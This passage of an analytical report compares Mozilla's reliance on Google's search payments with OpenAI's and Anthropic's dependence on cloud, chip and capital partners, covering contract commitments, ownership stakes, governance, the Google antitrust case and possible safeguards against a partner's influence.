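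## Which AI labs rely on one large partner, and for what?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest AI developers outside the big technology companies, each rely on a few partners, mainly for computing power. OpenAI came closest to Mozilla's position between 2019 and early 2025, when Microsoft was its largest investor and exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft still has a large stake in OpenAI, a share of its revenue and a licence to its models, but OpenAI now also buys from Microsoft's competitors. Anthropic has relied on Amazon and Google for money, chips and sales, though it has needed their money much less since its stock market listing in November 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to companies with their own data centres, so they do not depend on a partner in the same way.

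### How to tell whether a supplier has power

The management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that organisations tend to meet the demands of whoever controls the resources they need to survive. An outside party can therefore influence an organisation without owning shares or sitting on its board. Its influence depends on how vital the resource is, how freely it can withhold the resource, and how few alternatives the organisation has.

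Payer dependence is reliance on one outside party for a resource that an organisation cannot soon replace. The resource may be revenue, capital or compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. It need not be a large expense. Electricity may be a small part of an office's budget, but work stops without it. An organisation can also survive losing a large source of income if it can cut its spending quickly.

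Mozilla depends heavily on Google by all three measures. Google's payments, about 71% of revenue in 2024, fund most of Mozilla's work. Google can choose each year not to renew the contract, and other search companies would probably pay much less.

### Capital, compute and revenue

A lab depends on capital when it needs investors to pay its bills until it earns enough to pay them. An investor can refuse to join the next funding round but cannot take back money the lab has already spent. The dependence ends if the lab becomes profitable or finds other investors. Until then, investors can ask for votes, board seats or targets the lab must meet before it gets the rest of the money.

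Compute is harder to replace because a lab uses it constantly. If a supplier cut it off, the lab would have to stop training models and might be unable to serve its customers. Even a lab with enough money could not replace the supply quickly, because data centres take years to build and other companies have already reserved much of the available compute. The lab may also have to adapt software it wrote for one kind of chip. Compute contracts often run for many years, which protects the lab from losing its supply but also makes it hard to switch suppliers.

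Mozilla depends on Google for revenue, and this kind of dependence usually becomes dangerous when a contract comes up for renewal. An AI lab with many customers can still be dependent in a similar way if most of them buy through another company's online marketplace, because that company can raise its fees or promote its own models.

The same cloud company may invest in an AI lab, rent it servers that the lab pays for with the investment, and sell the lab's models to its own customers.

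### OpenAI's years with one cloud provider

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a company in 2019 to raise more money than donors would give. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Microsoft announced a further investment over several years, which press reports put at $10 billion. Its total investment had passed $13 billion by July 2026, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026).

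During those years OpenAI depended on Microsoft for capital and compute, and exclusivity terms kept it from turning to others. Microsoft began to relax those terms in January 2025, when it let OpenAI use other clouds for new capacity but kept a right of first refusal, so it could take the business before another cloud did. It gave up that right in October 2025 as part of a wider restructuring, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

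OpenAI was already signing up other suppliers. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported a contract with Oracle worth $300 billion over about five years. That month CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of Nvidia chips, said its contracts with OpenAI were worth up to $22.4 billion. In November Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI also made chip deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

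OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft was about 41% of the combined value of its four cloud commitments, and its contract with Oracle was larger. This share is only a rough guide, because the contracts run for different periods and OpenAI has made further deals since. Still, after using one cloud provider for more than five years, OpenAI found several others within about a year of being free to look.

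OpenAI has also broadened its sources of capital. Amazon has completed a $50 billion investment in the company for a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites a Financial Times report of 31 July 2026. Amazon paid nearly four times as much as Microsoft for a far smaller share because Microsoft invested when OpenAI was worth much less.

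### What Microsoft still holds

Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement again in 2026. Under the terms Malik described in July, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property through 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others. OpenAI can also offer all its products through any cloud, whereas it previously had to keep some of the products it sells to software developers on Azure.

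Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner. OpenAI's new products are due to launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, unless Microsoft cannot or chooses not to support them. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, now subject to a cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from OpenAI's technology. Earlier versions of the agreement tied some terms to OpenAI achieving artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people.

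These terms make it easier for OpenAI to leave, but a break would still affect the two companies differently. Microsoft could keep using the technology it licenses until 2032. OpenAI would have to replace any computing power it still bought from Azure, and would presumably have to continue its revenue payments. The $250 billion of Azure purchases also remains. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still listed it among OpenAI's plans at the end of October.

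Microsoft is OpenAI's largest corporate shareholder, but it has been reducing its own reliance on the company. It has added Claude models from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, to parts of its AI assistant, Copilot, and has bought shares in Anthropic.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and powers

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Microsoft held about 27%, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors the rest. Microsoft's and the Foundation's stakes have probably shrunk since, because OpenAI has brought in new shareholders. If OpenAI issued new shares for Amazon's 5% stake, that alone would have reduced Microsoft's stake to just under 26% and the Foundation's to just under 25%.

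The Foundation's main power is to appoint and remove the company's directors, whatever the size of its stake. Microsoft cannot do this, even though it held slightly more of the shares. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the company's value rises steeply over 15 years.

Unlike Mozilla's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation shares ownership with investors who expect a return. The foundation's wealth also depends on the company's valuation. In early December 2026, OpenAI was still unlisted, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation was $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, a 1% stake would be worth $12.5 billion.

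### What Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's business, but has no non-profit parent. Two of its main suppliers are also its largest corporate backers.

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026 and had offered another $15 billion in financing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). These add up to the commitment of up to $33 billion cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, some of which depends on milestones.

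Google pledged Anthropic up to $40 billion in April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). It provided $10 billion at once and attached conditions to the other $30 billion. According to Rijo (2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), Google can tie that money to Anthropic's revenue, though Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it published. Microsoft had committed up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion in November 2025.

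The listing changed where Anthropic's capital comes from. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported receiving about $91.6 billion from the public offering. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC together paid a further $26 billion for shares in a private sale. The public offering supplied about 78% of the new money.

Some of the $26 billion was money Google had already promised. Its purchase of about $10 billion counted towards that earlier commitment and left $10 billion for Anthropic to draw later, as Zinner (2026) explained in *Anthropic After the IPO*. But Google has now paid the first $10 billion, so Anthropic no longer has to meet Google's conditions to get it.

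### Large stakes without votes

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, not counting a small dilution from extra shares that the banks sold. The share price implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which made those stakes worth roughly $219 billion and $201 billion.

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic. They hold Class N shares, which carry the same right to profits as ordinary shares but no vote except where the law requires one, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon and Google therefore cannot use these shares to elect a director, though the shares generally become voting shares if sold to an unconnected buyer.

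The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. The founders control the vote for the other three, and the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

These rules prevent Amazon and Google from controlling Anthropic as shareholders. They do less to limit any influence the partners gain by supplying its chips or lending it money. Contracts govern those arrangements, and Zinner pointed out that they give suppliers rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. There is no public evidence that a supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

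### Anthropic's $895 billion of compute commitments

Anthropic's compute commitments came to $895.4 billion in the version of its prospectus filed at the start of November 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Totals vary with the contracts included. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in the October filing, while *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) used a narrower measure of the same filing.

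The table compares the largest named suppliers with the November total. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the figures for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports the Broadcom and SpaceX figures from the October filing.

| Supplier | Commitment | Approximate share of $895.4 billion |
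|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | 18% |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 14% |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 13% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 12% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 5% |

The shares are approximate because the table mixes minimums with a maximum, and they hold only if the total includes all five suppliers. On these figures, each company supplies less than a fifth of Anthropic's future compute. But Broadcom also helps Google develop Google's AI chips, called TPUs. If all the Broadcom equipment used TPUs, nearly a third of the commitments would rely on Google's chip technology.

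Anthropic can move work between suppliers more easily than most buyers can. It uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. Its own software assigns each job to suitable chips across clouds. The company says this took "years of significant investment to build", as Forlini reported, and reduces its dependence on any one supplier.

Anthropic still has less freedom than its number of suppliers suggests, because a second supplier is useful in an emergency only if it has chips to spare. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the market for compute "intensely competitive" and warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which make competing AI products, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

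Outsiders may not know about every supplier. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, but both sides named only four of them. The prospectus does not mention Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion.

### How hard it would be for Anthropic to leave

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments even if it does not use the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it. The Google and Microsoft contracts run to 2033 and Amazon's to 2036. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a more flexible contract with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can cancel it, so Anthropic could leave early but could also lose the capacity.

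Anthropic's customers have not made similar promises. They can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate, slightly less than those commitments.

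That is less alarming than it sounds, because revenue has been growing quickly. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but 55% of revenue a year later. The roughly $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from the share sales would also be enough to cover the coming year's commitments. The risk is greater in later years, when the money from the listing will be gone but the contracts will still be running.

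Anthropic is trying to rely less on its competitors through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Other companies will find the sites and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the equipment. The arrangement gives Anthropic more control than renting from a rival's cloud but creates a new dependence on Broadcom, which supplies equipment and has offered to help finance the rent.

Under an agreement from March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of IOU, instead of cash rent. The notes carry 9% annual interest, added to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.31 billion in three years. Notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement carry 13%, and the same note would grow to about $1.47 billion. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, so it is a supplier, a potential lender and a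 part-owner.

### Contract terms the labs do not publish

Anthropic had to publish many of its contracts when it listed its shares, but it blacked out prices and other details. OpenAI, which is not listed, discloses less. The best official account of what such contracts can contain is the US Federal Trade Commission's January 2025 staff report on partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. The commission used its legal powers to demand information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. Its staff often described a right without saying which company held it, to protect commercial secrets.

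The cloud companies received large stakes in the labs and, in some cases, a share of their revenue. Some also gained exclusivity, or a right to be consulted on or to influence certain decisions. A partner could therefore have a say in a lab's business without a vote on its board.

The contracts also required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a lab that must spend $800 million of it on the company's servers. The investor gets shares in the lab and receives most of its cash back as sales, though it has to pay to run the servers. The lab gets the compute it needs, but it now depends on the investor to supply it and has only $200 million to spend elsewhere.

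Some partners also received financial and technical information that other companies could not get. The commission's staff warned that such partnerships could make it more costly for labs to switch clouds and harder for other AI developers to get compute and hire skilled engineers.

The report describes contracts from before the changes of the past two years, and OpenAI's exclusivity has since ended. The concern about information still applies. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute, which could help them compete with it.

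### When the partner needs the lab

A supplier is less likely to cut off a lab that it depends on for revenue. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and that OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at the end of June. In the following quarter, Microsoft took in about $10 billion from OpenAI, nearly 11% of its total revenue, 24matins reported in October.

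OpenAI matters even more to Microsoft's AI business, the part of the company that investors expect to grow. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis that attributed about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. If that is right, Microsoft's AI business depends on OpenAI about as heavily as Mozilla's whole budget depends on Google, although Microsoft has many other businesses.

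Suppliers also depend on labs through unfilled orders, which are work contracted for but not yet delivered. Google had at least $121.3 billion of such orders from Anthropic in November 2026, and Amazon had at least $110 billion. Cloud companies build data centres to fill these orders, and investors treat the orders as evidence of future sales. If a lab could not pay, its supplier would have to find other customers for the expensive buildings and chips.

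Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude to their cloud customers and collect a fee from Anthropic. Cloud marketplaces accounted for about $7.8 billion, or 48%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic needs these marketplaces to reach many of its customers, but a cloud company that removed Claude would lose the fees and might lose customers to a rival that still offered it.

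The partners' shares give them another reason to want the labs to succeed. Amazon booked a gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026. A dispute that damaged Anthropic would reduce both the value of Amazon's stake and its future cloud sales.

This mutual dependence makes a sudden break unlikely, but the labs are more exposed to one than their suppliers. A lab that lost its main source of compute could be unable to serve its customers the same day, while its supplier would lose some income and might soon rent the chips to someone else. The supplier's position is strongest while chips are scarce. If the industry builds too many data centres, labs will have more choice of supplier, and losing a lab will hurt a supplier more.

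### Mozilla, OpenAI and Anthropic compared

In the second row, Mozilla's percentage is a share of the money it received in one year, while the labs' percentages are shares of the spending they have promised over many years.

| | Mozilla | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Revenue | Compute, and until recently capital | Compute, with cloud marketplaces as a sales channel |
| Share from the largest partner | Google: about 71% of revenue (2024) | Microsoft: about 41% of four large cloud commitments, with Oracle's larger (2025) | Broadcom: about 18% of compute commitments; Google: at least 14% (October and November 2026) |
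| Alternatives | Few, and likely to pay less | Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and others | Several clouds and four families of chips, but little spare capacity |
| Exit terms | Contracts of at most one year (since February 2026) | Free to use any cloud, but with a revenue share to 2030 and a Microsoft licence to 2032 (July 2026) | Minimum payments to the three main clouds whether or not it uses them, under contracts to 2033 or 2036 (November 2026) |
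| Partner's own stake | None | Microsoft: about 27% (October 2025), probably less since | Amazon: 14.6%; Google: 13.4%, both without ordinary votes (November 2026) |

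## What does Mozilla's record suggest for those labs, and where does the comparison fail?

Mozilla's history suggests that a mission-bound owner cannot free an AI lab from a partner the lab needs. It also suggests that the partner's influence will show most clearly when something threatens the partnership, and that a secure income can delay the search for alternatives. The point about owners applies well to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the point about delay applies poorly. In early 2025 Anthropic opposed a proposal to make Google sell its stake in the company, using arguments much like Mozilla's. The comparison is weakest on the labs' missions, because a lab that takes safety seriously may have to hold back the product its partners profit from.

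### Why a mission-bound owner is not enough

Mozilla's record suggests that having a mission-bound parent does not free a company from dependence on one payer. The Foundation held every vote in the Corporation for two decades, but that control did not end the dependence, and Google still supplied about 71% of the group's revenue in 2024. Thunderbird, in the same group, depends on no single payer.

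OpenAI's history is similar. Its non-profit controlled the company throughout the years when Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft once Microsoft relaxed those terms and other companies offered capacity. The non-profit may have helped, since Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in the same restructuring that settled the non-profit's stake. But the non-profit's control had not been enough in the six years before. Anthropic has no non-profit parent, and it has spread its orders among at least five large suppliers.

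Mozilla's example also weakens a defence that Anthropic has used. In February 2025 Anthropic told the court in the search case that Google was a minority investor with non-voting shares, no board seat and no exclusive rights to Anthropic's products, according to MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025). TipRanks, citing a New York Times report on the court filings, put Google's stake at 14%, capped at 15%. But Mozilla defended Google's payments in court even though Google owned no part of it.

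### When a partner's influence shows

While Google was paying it, Mozilla blocked tracking cookies and kept the tool that ad blockers need. It came closest to siding with Google over the proposed ban on such payments. If labs behave the same way, they will protect the partnership when it is under threat and otherwise act independently fairly often. This prediction would be wrong if labs regularly shaped ordinary decisions to suit a partner whose support was secure.

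Influence may seem to be concentrated in disputes over payments partly because those disputes are public and outsiders can read the court briefs, whereas ideas that employees decide not to raise remain invisible to them. Firefox's treatment of search advertisements shows that the payments can also affect everyday design, at least where a design would reduce the payments.

There is some evidence that Google's other partners are cautious in their everyday business. The September 2025 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia records that Motorola feared retaliation from Google if it made a deal with Microsoft. The mobile network AT&T worried that adding Perplexity's AI assistant might breach its Google contract. Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, had compared Google to a "mob boss".

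Judge Mehta gave this evidence little weight because nobody produced a case of retaliation, whereas the court in the earlier Microsoft litigation had found that Microsoft both threatened and punished Apple and Intel. But a partner can have influence without ever retaliating, because a company that fears punishment may hold back. Mozilla did act against Google's interests, so its record may be a poor guide to how a more cautious company would behave.

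### Anthropic's fight over Google's stake

In November 2024 the Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell its AI investments and to bar the company from making new ones. The clause applied to "any company that controls a search access point or an AI product", according to Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025). The department reasoned that AI companies might become competitors in search, and that Google could entrench its monopoly by investing in them. The Edge Singapore cited people familiar with the department's thinking who said the clause was meant to cover Anthropic. By March 2025 Google had invested $3 billion in Anthropic and Amazon had invested $8 billion, GZERO Media reported.

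Anthropic asked to take part in the case on 14 February 2025. It mainly argued that a "forced, expedited sale" could lower its market value and make it harder to raise money (quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*). A seller with a deadline may have to accept a low price, and new investors may then use that price to value the whole company. For example, if a forced sale cut Anthropic's valuation from $60 billion to $45 billion, Anthropic would have to give up about 6.7% of the company instead of 5% to raise $3 billion.

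Anthropic also objected that Google's AI investments "were never part of this case". It said losing Google would give an "unjustified windfall" to larger competitors, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's own Gemini. Anthropic had committed heavily to chips made by Google and Amazon and used both companies' clouds. Because the clause also barred Google from collaborating with AI companies, Anthropic could have lost some of its compute as well as an investor. Google took no position on Anthropic's request.

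The government would accept a written brief but opposed testimony from Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's leaders. It argued that Anthropic had known since October that a split was possible, and that there was too little time to question Brown before the April hearing (MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*).

About a week later, on 7 March, the government dropped the forced sale. The US Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) says that evidence gathered for the hearing had shown a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The government still worried that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of Google's deals instead.

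It is unclear how much Anthropic contributed to this change. The official reason resembles Anthropic's argument, but Google had also argued that national security required it to keep its AI investments. Mintz connected the change with the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulating AI. Any of these three influences could have been enough to bring it about.

The government considered Anthropic's request to submit witness statements moot, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Anthropic View Of Google Search Fix Is Now Moot*. Anthropic still objected that the notice rule would delay future investment and disrupt its relationship with "a significant strategic partner" (MLex's *Anthropic intervention in US DOJ's Google search case still needed, company says*, 2025). Mehta denied the request in April (Perlman, *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*, 2025).

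In May Anthropic filed a brief with two technology industry groups, TechNet and Engine Advocacy. They predicted that advance notice would probably deter Google from investing in smaller AI companies at all (Godoy, 2025, *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*).

That prediction is hard to believe for large investments, because the rule would have imposed a 30-day wait, which is short for a company committing billions of dollars. The brief's objection to the rule's breadth was more convincing. TechNet says that Google would have had to hand over confidential information, and that the rule could even have restricted Google's part in TechNet's advocacy if other companies with AI products were involved. Mehta rejected the rule that September, but his reason was that Google's illegal conduct had not involved any acquisition or joint venture.

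### How Anthropic's argument compares with Mozilla's

| | Mozilla | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the proposal threatened | Payments worth about 85% of its US revenue | Its valuation, future investment and possibly some compute |
| Who would gain, in its view | Google and Apple, as owners of the remaining browser engines | OpenAI, Meta and Google's Gemini |
| Link to Google's illegal conduct | Its contract was one of those at issue | None |
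| What it asked for in 2025 | An exemption for independent browsers | No forced sale, and later no advance notice |
| Result in the trial court | Google may keep paying all its partners | The government dropped the sale, and Mehta rejected the notice rule |

Both companies argued that separating them from Google would help Google. Mozilla (2025) asked for remedies that avoided "unintended harm to competition and innovation" in browsers. According to TechCentral.ie (2026), Mozilla said in its August 2026 brief that a payment ban would give large technology companies more power over the internet. Anthropic warned in its May 2025 brief that without Google's investments, the largest technology companies, "including Google itself", would dominate advanced AI.

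The argument may well be right in both cases. It also helps Google, which can fund a smaller competitor and then benefit when that competitor asks a court to leave the funding in place. When Google announced its appeal in January 2026, Mulholland cited "compelling testimony from browser makers like Apple and Mozilla" in the company's defence.

Mozilla, though, would have lost money it needed every year to pay its staff, while Anthropic would have kept what Google had already invested. A forced sale of Google's stake would have hurt Anthropic mainly through its valuation and later fundraising. Amazon had also invested more than twice as much as Google. In November 2026 Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion from the public, which suggests it could find capital elsewhere, although Google's support in the meantime may have helped it get that far.

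Anthropic had a stronger legal argument than Mozilla. Mehta thought the reasons for a payment ban were "sound" and refused to impose one mainly because it might harm others. He could reject the notice rule without weighing any harm to Anthropic, because the rule had too little to do with the violation.

The government also treated the two companies differently. In 2025 it dropped its request for the forced sale because of possible side effects in AI, a market outside the search case. In 2026 it told the appeals court that a judge may not sacrifice competition in search to protect competition in browsers. These positions do not strictly conflict, because a plaintiff can choose what to ask for, while a judge must follow the law. Still, the government gave AI companies the kind of consideration it says the court cannot give Mozilla. TechNet's account of the trial covers both Mozilla's testimony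 and the joint brief with Anthropic but does not compare them.

Mozilla has kept filing briefs because the payment ban is still before the appeals court. The U.S. Department of Justice listed Mozilla, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that had filed briefs there by October 2026, but not Anthropic, which no longer faced a possible forced sale. That fits the idea that companies speak up for a partner when the partnership is at risk. Apple and Samsung also filed briefs, though Apple could survive without Google's money. Since companies defend valuable deals whether or not they depend on them, Anthropic's filings are weak evidence that Google influenced anything else Anthropic did.

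### Labs that have gone against a partner or customer

OpenAI acted against Microsoft's commercial interests when it placed huge orders with Oracle, Amazon and other suppliers, much as Mozilla did when it left Google for Yahoo. TechNet reports that an OpenAI witness in the search case also described the benefits of access to Google's search index and said the company would be interested in buying Chrome. The testimony was against Google's interests but not obviously against Microsoft's, since Microsoft competes with Google in search and browsers.

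Anthropic's best-known conflict is with a customer, the US government. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

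Anthropic was evidently willing to accept serious harm to its business to keep limits on how customers use its models. But it did not need the Pentagon to train those models, whereas losing Amazon or Google would cut its supply of chips. A closer test would be whether a lab publicly supports a rule that costs its main supplier money, such as a limit on what cloud companies may do with information about their customers. Mozilla did something comparable when it campaigned for rules that would weaken Chrome.

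### Does a secure income delay the search for alternatives?

Mozilla waited until 2025 to make growth outside search a main measure of success. But its history is ambiguous, because a free browser has few other good ways to earn money.

Apple provides better evidence on this point. Mehta's opinion quotes Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, as saying he could not disagree that Google's payments had been a disincentive for Apple to build a search engine. Those payments came to an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Apple had the money to build one and did not need Google's to survive, but it would have had to give up the payments for a product that might earn less. A generous deal can therefore discourage a company from pursuing alternatives even when the company does not depend on the money.

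The labs have mostly done the opposite with compute. OpenAI signed up several new suppliers within about a year of being allowed to, which suggests that its contract, more than comfort, had kept it from doing so earlier. Anthropic already used both Google's and Amazon's chips in early 2025 and has added suppliers since. Demand for AI has grown so fast that one contract rarely gives a lab enough capacity to stop looking for more.

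That could change if growth slows. Anthropic's minimum payments to its main cloud suppliers run into the 2030s. If it had more compute than it needed, a new supplier would have to be cheap enough to justify leaving paid-for capacity idle. Labs that stopped looking for suppliers at that point would be doing what Apple did.

### Where the labs differ from Mozilla

The most obvious difference is the amount of money. Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of compute commitments due in the year after September 2026, more than a hundred times Mozilla's total planned spending for 2026. Few companies can supply capital or chips on that scale, so each partner is harder to replace. But most partners cannot meet the need alone, which pushes labs to find several.

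Outside shareholders give a lab another source of money. Unlike the Mozilla Corporation, Anthropic could sell shares to the public. But shareholders expect the lab to grow, and they may object if it risks a valuable partnership or gives up sales for its mission. Mozilla had no outside investors who might have questioned the expense of maintaining its own browser engine, Gecko, instead of using Google's.

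A lab can also play its suppliers against one another. Mozilla had little chance to do this, because no other search company could earn as much from Firefox's users. If Amazon demanded an unwelcome change, Anthropic could threaten to move future orders to Google, but the threat would work only if Google didn't want the same change. All of Anthropic's cloud partners presumably want it to buy more compute and sell more access to its models, so having several of them offers little protection against pressure to grow.

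Like these labs, Mozilla depended on a partner that also competed with it, since Google paid Mozilla for years while promoting Chrome. But a lab is more vulnerable, because a cloud company can keep chips for its own models when they are scarce, whereas Google gave up no scarce resource by paying Mozilla.

When Mehta refused to ban the payments, he was also relying on AI companies to challenge Google. Critics writing in ProMarket, who filed a brief in the appeal, said this reasoning ignored history and how the AI market works. Anthropic's position supports their doubts, because it is one of the companies expected to restrain Google but relies on Google for chips and capital. But a lab that competes with its supplier has a strong reason to look for other suppliers.

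The most important difference between Mozilla and the labs is their missions. Mozilla's goal of an open web with more than one browser engine rarely required it to reduce Google's income. More Firefox users meant more searches, which suited both companies. A lab's mission may require it to delay a model, restrict who can use it or withdraw it from sale. Its partners could then lose cloud revenue, marketplace fees and some of the value of their shares.

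Minimum payments would leave much of the cost with the lab. Suppose a safety problem forced Anthropic to stop selling all its models for a month. At its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, it would lose about $5.7 billion, while its compute commitments would average about $5.9 billion a month. Delaying a new model would cost far less, because customers could keep using the old ones. Still, managers who know these numbers have a reason to hope that a safety problem is minor, even without pressure from a partner.

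Mozilla faced this kind of conflict over search advertisements, which it let users block but never blocked by default. A lab under similar pressure might offer careful customers stricter settings while keeping the profitable settings as the default.

### What safeguards would cost

**A cap on one partner's share.** Anthropic's 15% limit on Google's ownership would not have helped Mozilla, because Google owned no shares in it. Mozilla would have needed a cap on Google's share of its revenue. If that cap had been half in 2024, Mozilla would have had to turn down about $292 million of the $486 million and run a deficit of about $200 million.

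A cap is much easier for a lab to adopt before it becomes dependent on a supplier. No company accounts for more than about 18% of Anthropic's compute commitments, so a 25% cap on each supplier would be easy for it to meet now. The same cap on each chip design would be harder to meet, because Google's TPUs could account for nearly a third.

Having several compute suppliers gives a lab only limited protection unless the extra suppliers can quickly take over important work. Firefox always offered several search engines, but most of the money came from the default. A lab could run a test like Mozilla's tests of Bing by moving one of its main jobs to another supplier for a week each year. It would have to pay for software that runs on different chips, and perhaps give up bulk discounts. The tests would probably cost Anthropic less than a lab that uses only one kind of chip, because Anthropic already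 spreads its work across several.

Mozilla had about three years of savings, but it still told the court that losing Google's payments might force it out of the browser market. Anthropic expected to keep roughly $117 billion from its share sales, which would cover about 20 months of its compute commitments at the coming year's rate, ignoring revenue and other expenses. A reserve covering six months of those commitments would require about $35 billion, which Anthropic could not then spend on research or new capacity. A reserve protects a lab much better against losing an investor than against losing a supplier, because cash is of little use if no supplier has chips to rent out.

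**Published contract terms.** Much of what outsiders know about Mozilla's deal with Google comes from litigation, and redactions still make Mozilla's strongest warnings hard to check. Publishing every price, which Anthropic has avoided, could weaken a lab's position in negotiations with other suppliers. Publishing the terms on exclusivity, termination, access to information and any right to influence the lab's decisions would do far less harm, and those terms matter most for its independence.

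An independent endowment would have freed the Mozilla Foundation from its stake in the Google search contract. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar problem because its wealth depends on OpenAI's valuation. It could reduce this dependence by selling some shares, since its power to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake. At OpenAI's latest target valuation, selling 1% of the company would fund a large staff of independent experts for many years, though the foundation would give up any later rise in the value of those shares. Anthropic's trustees already have no financial interest in the company.

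**Recusal from policy debates about the partner.** If Mozilla had stayed out of the search case, the court would have lost useful evidence about how Firefox users respond to a new default. A strict recusal rule would also have helped Google by stopping Mozilla from criticising Google's privacy labels and its power over Android. Such a rule could seriously harm a lab, because its competitors would still be free to argue for rules that hurt it.

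A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. The lab could give evidence and answer questions about its own business, disclose how much money it has at stake, and leave recommendations about the partner to a parent or trustees with separate funding. Under such a rule, Mozilla could have described its Bing experiments but could not have told the appeals court that the existing remedies were good enough.
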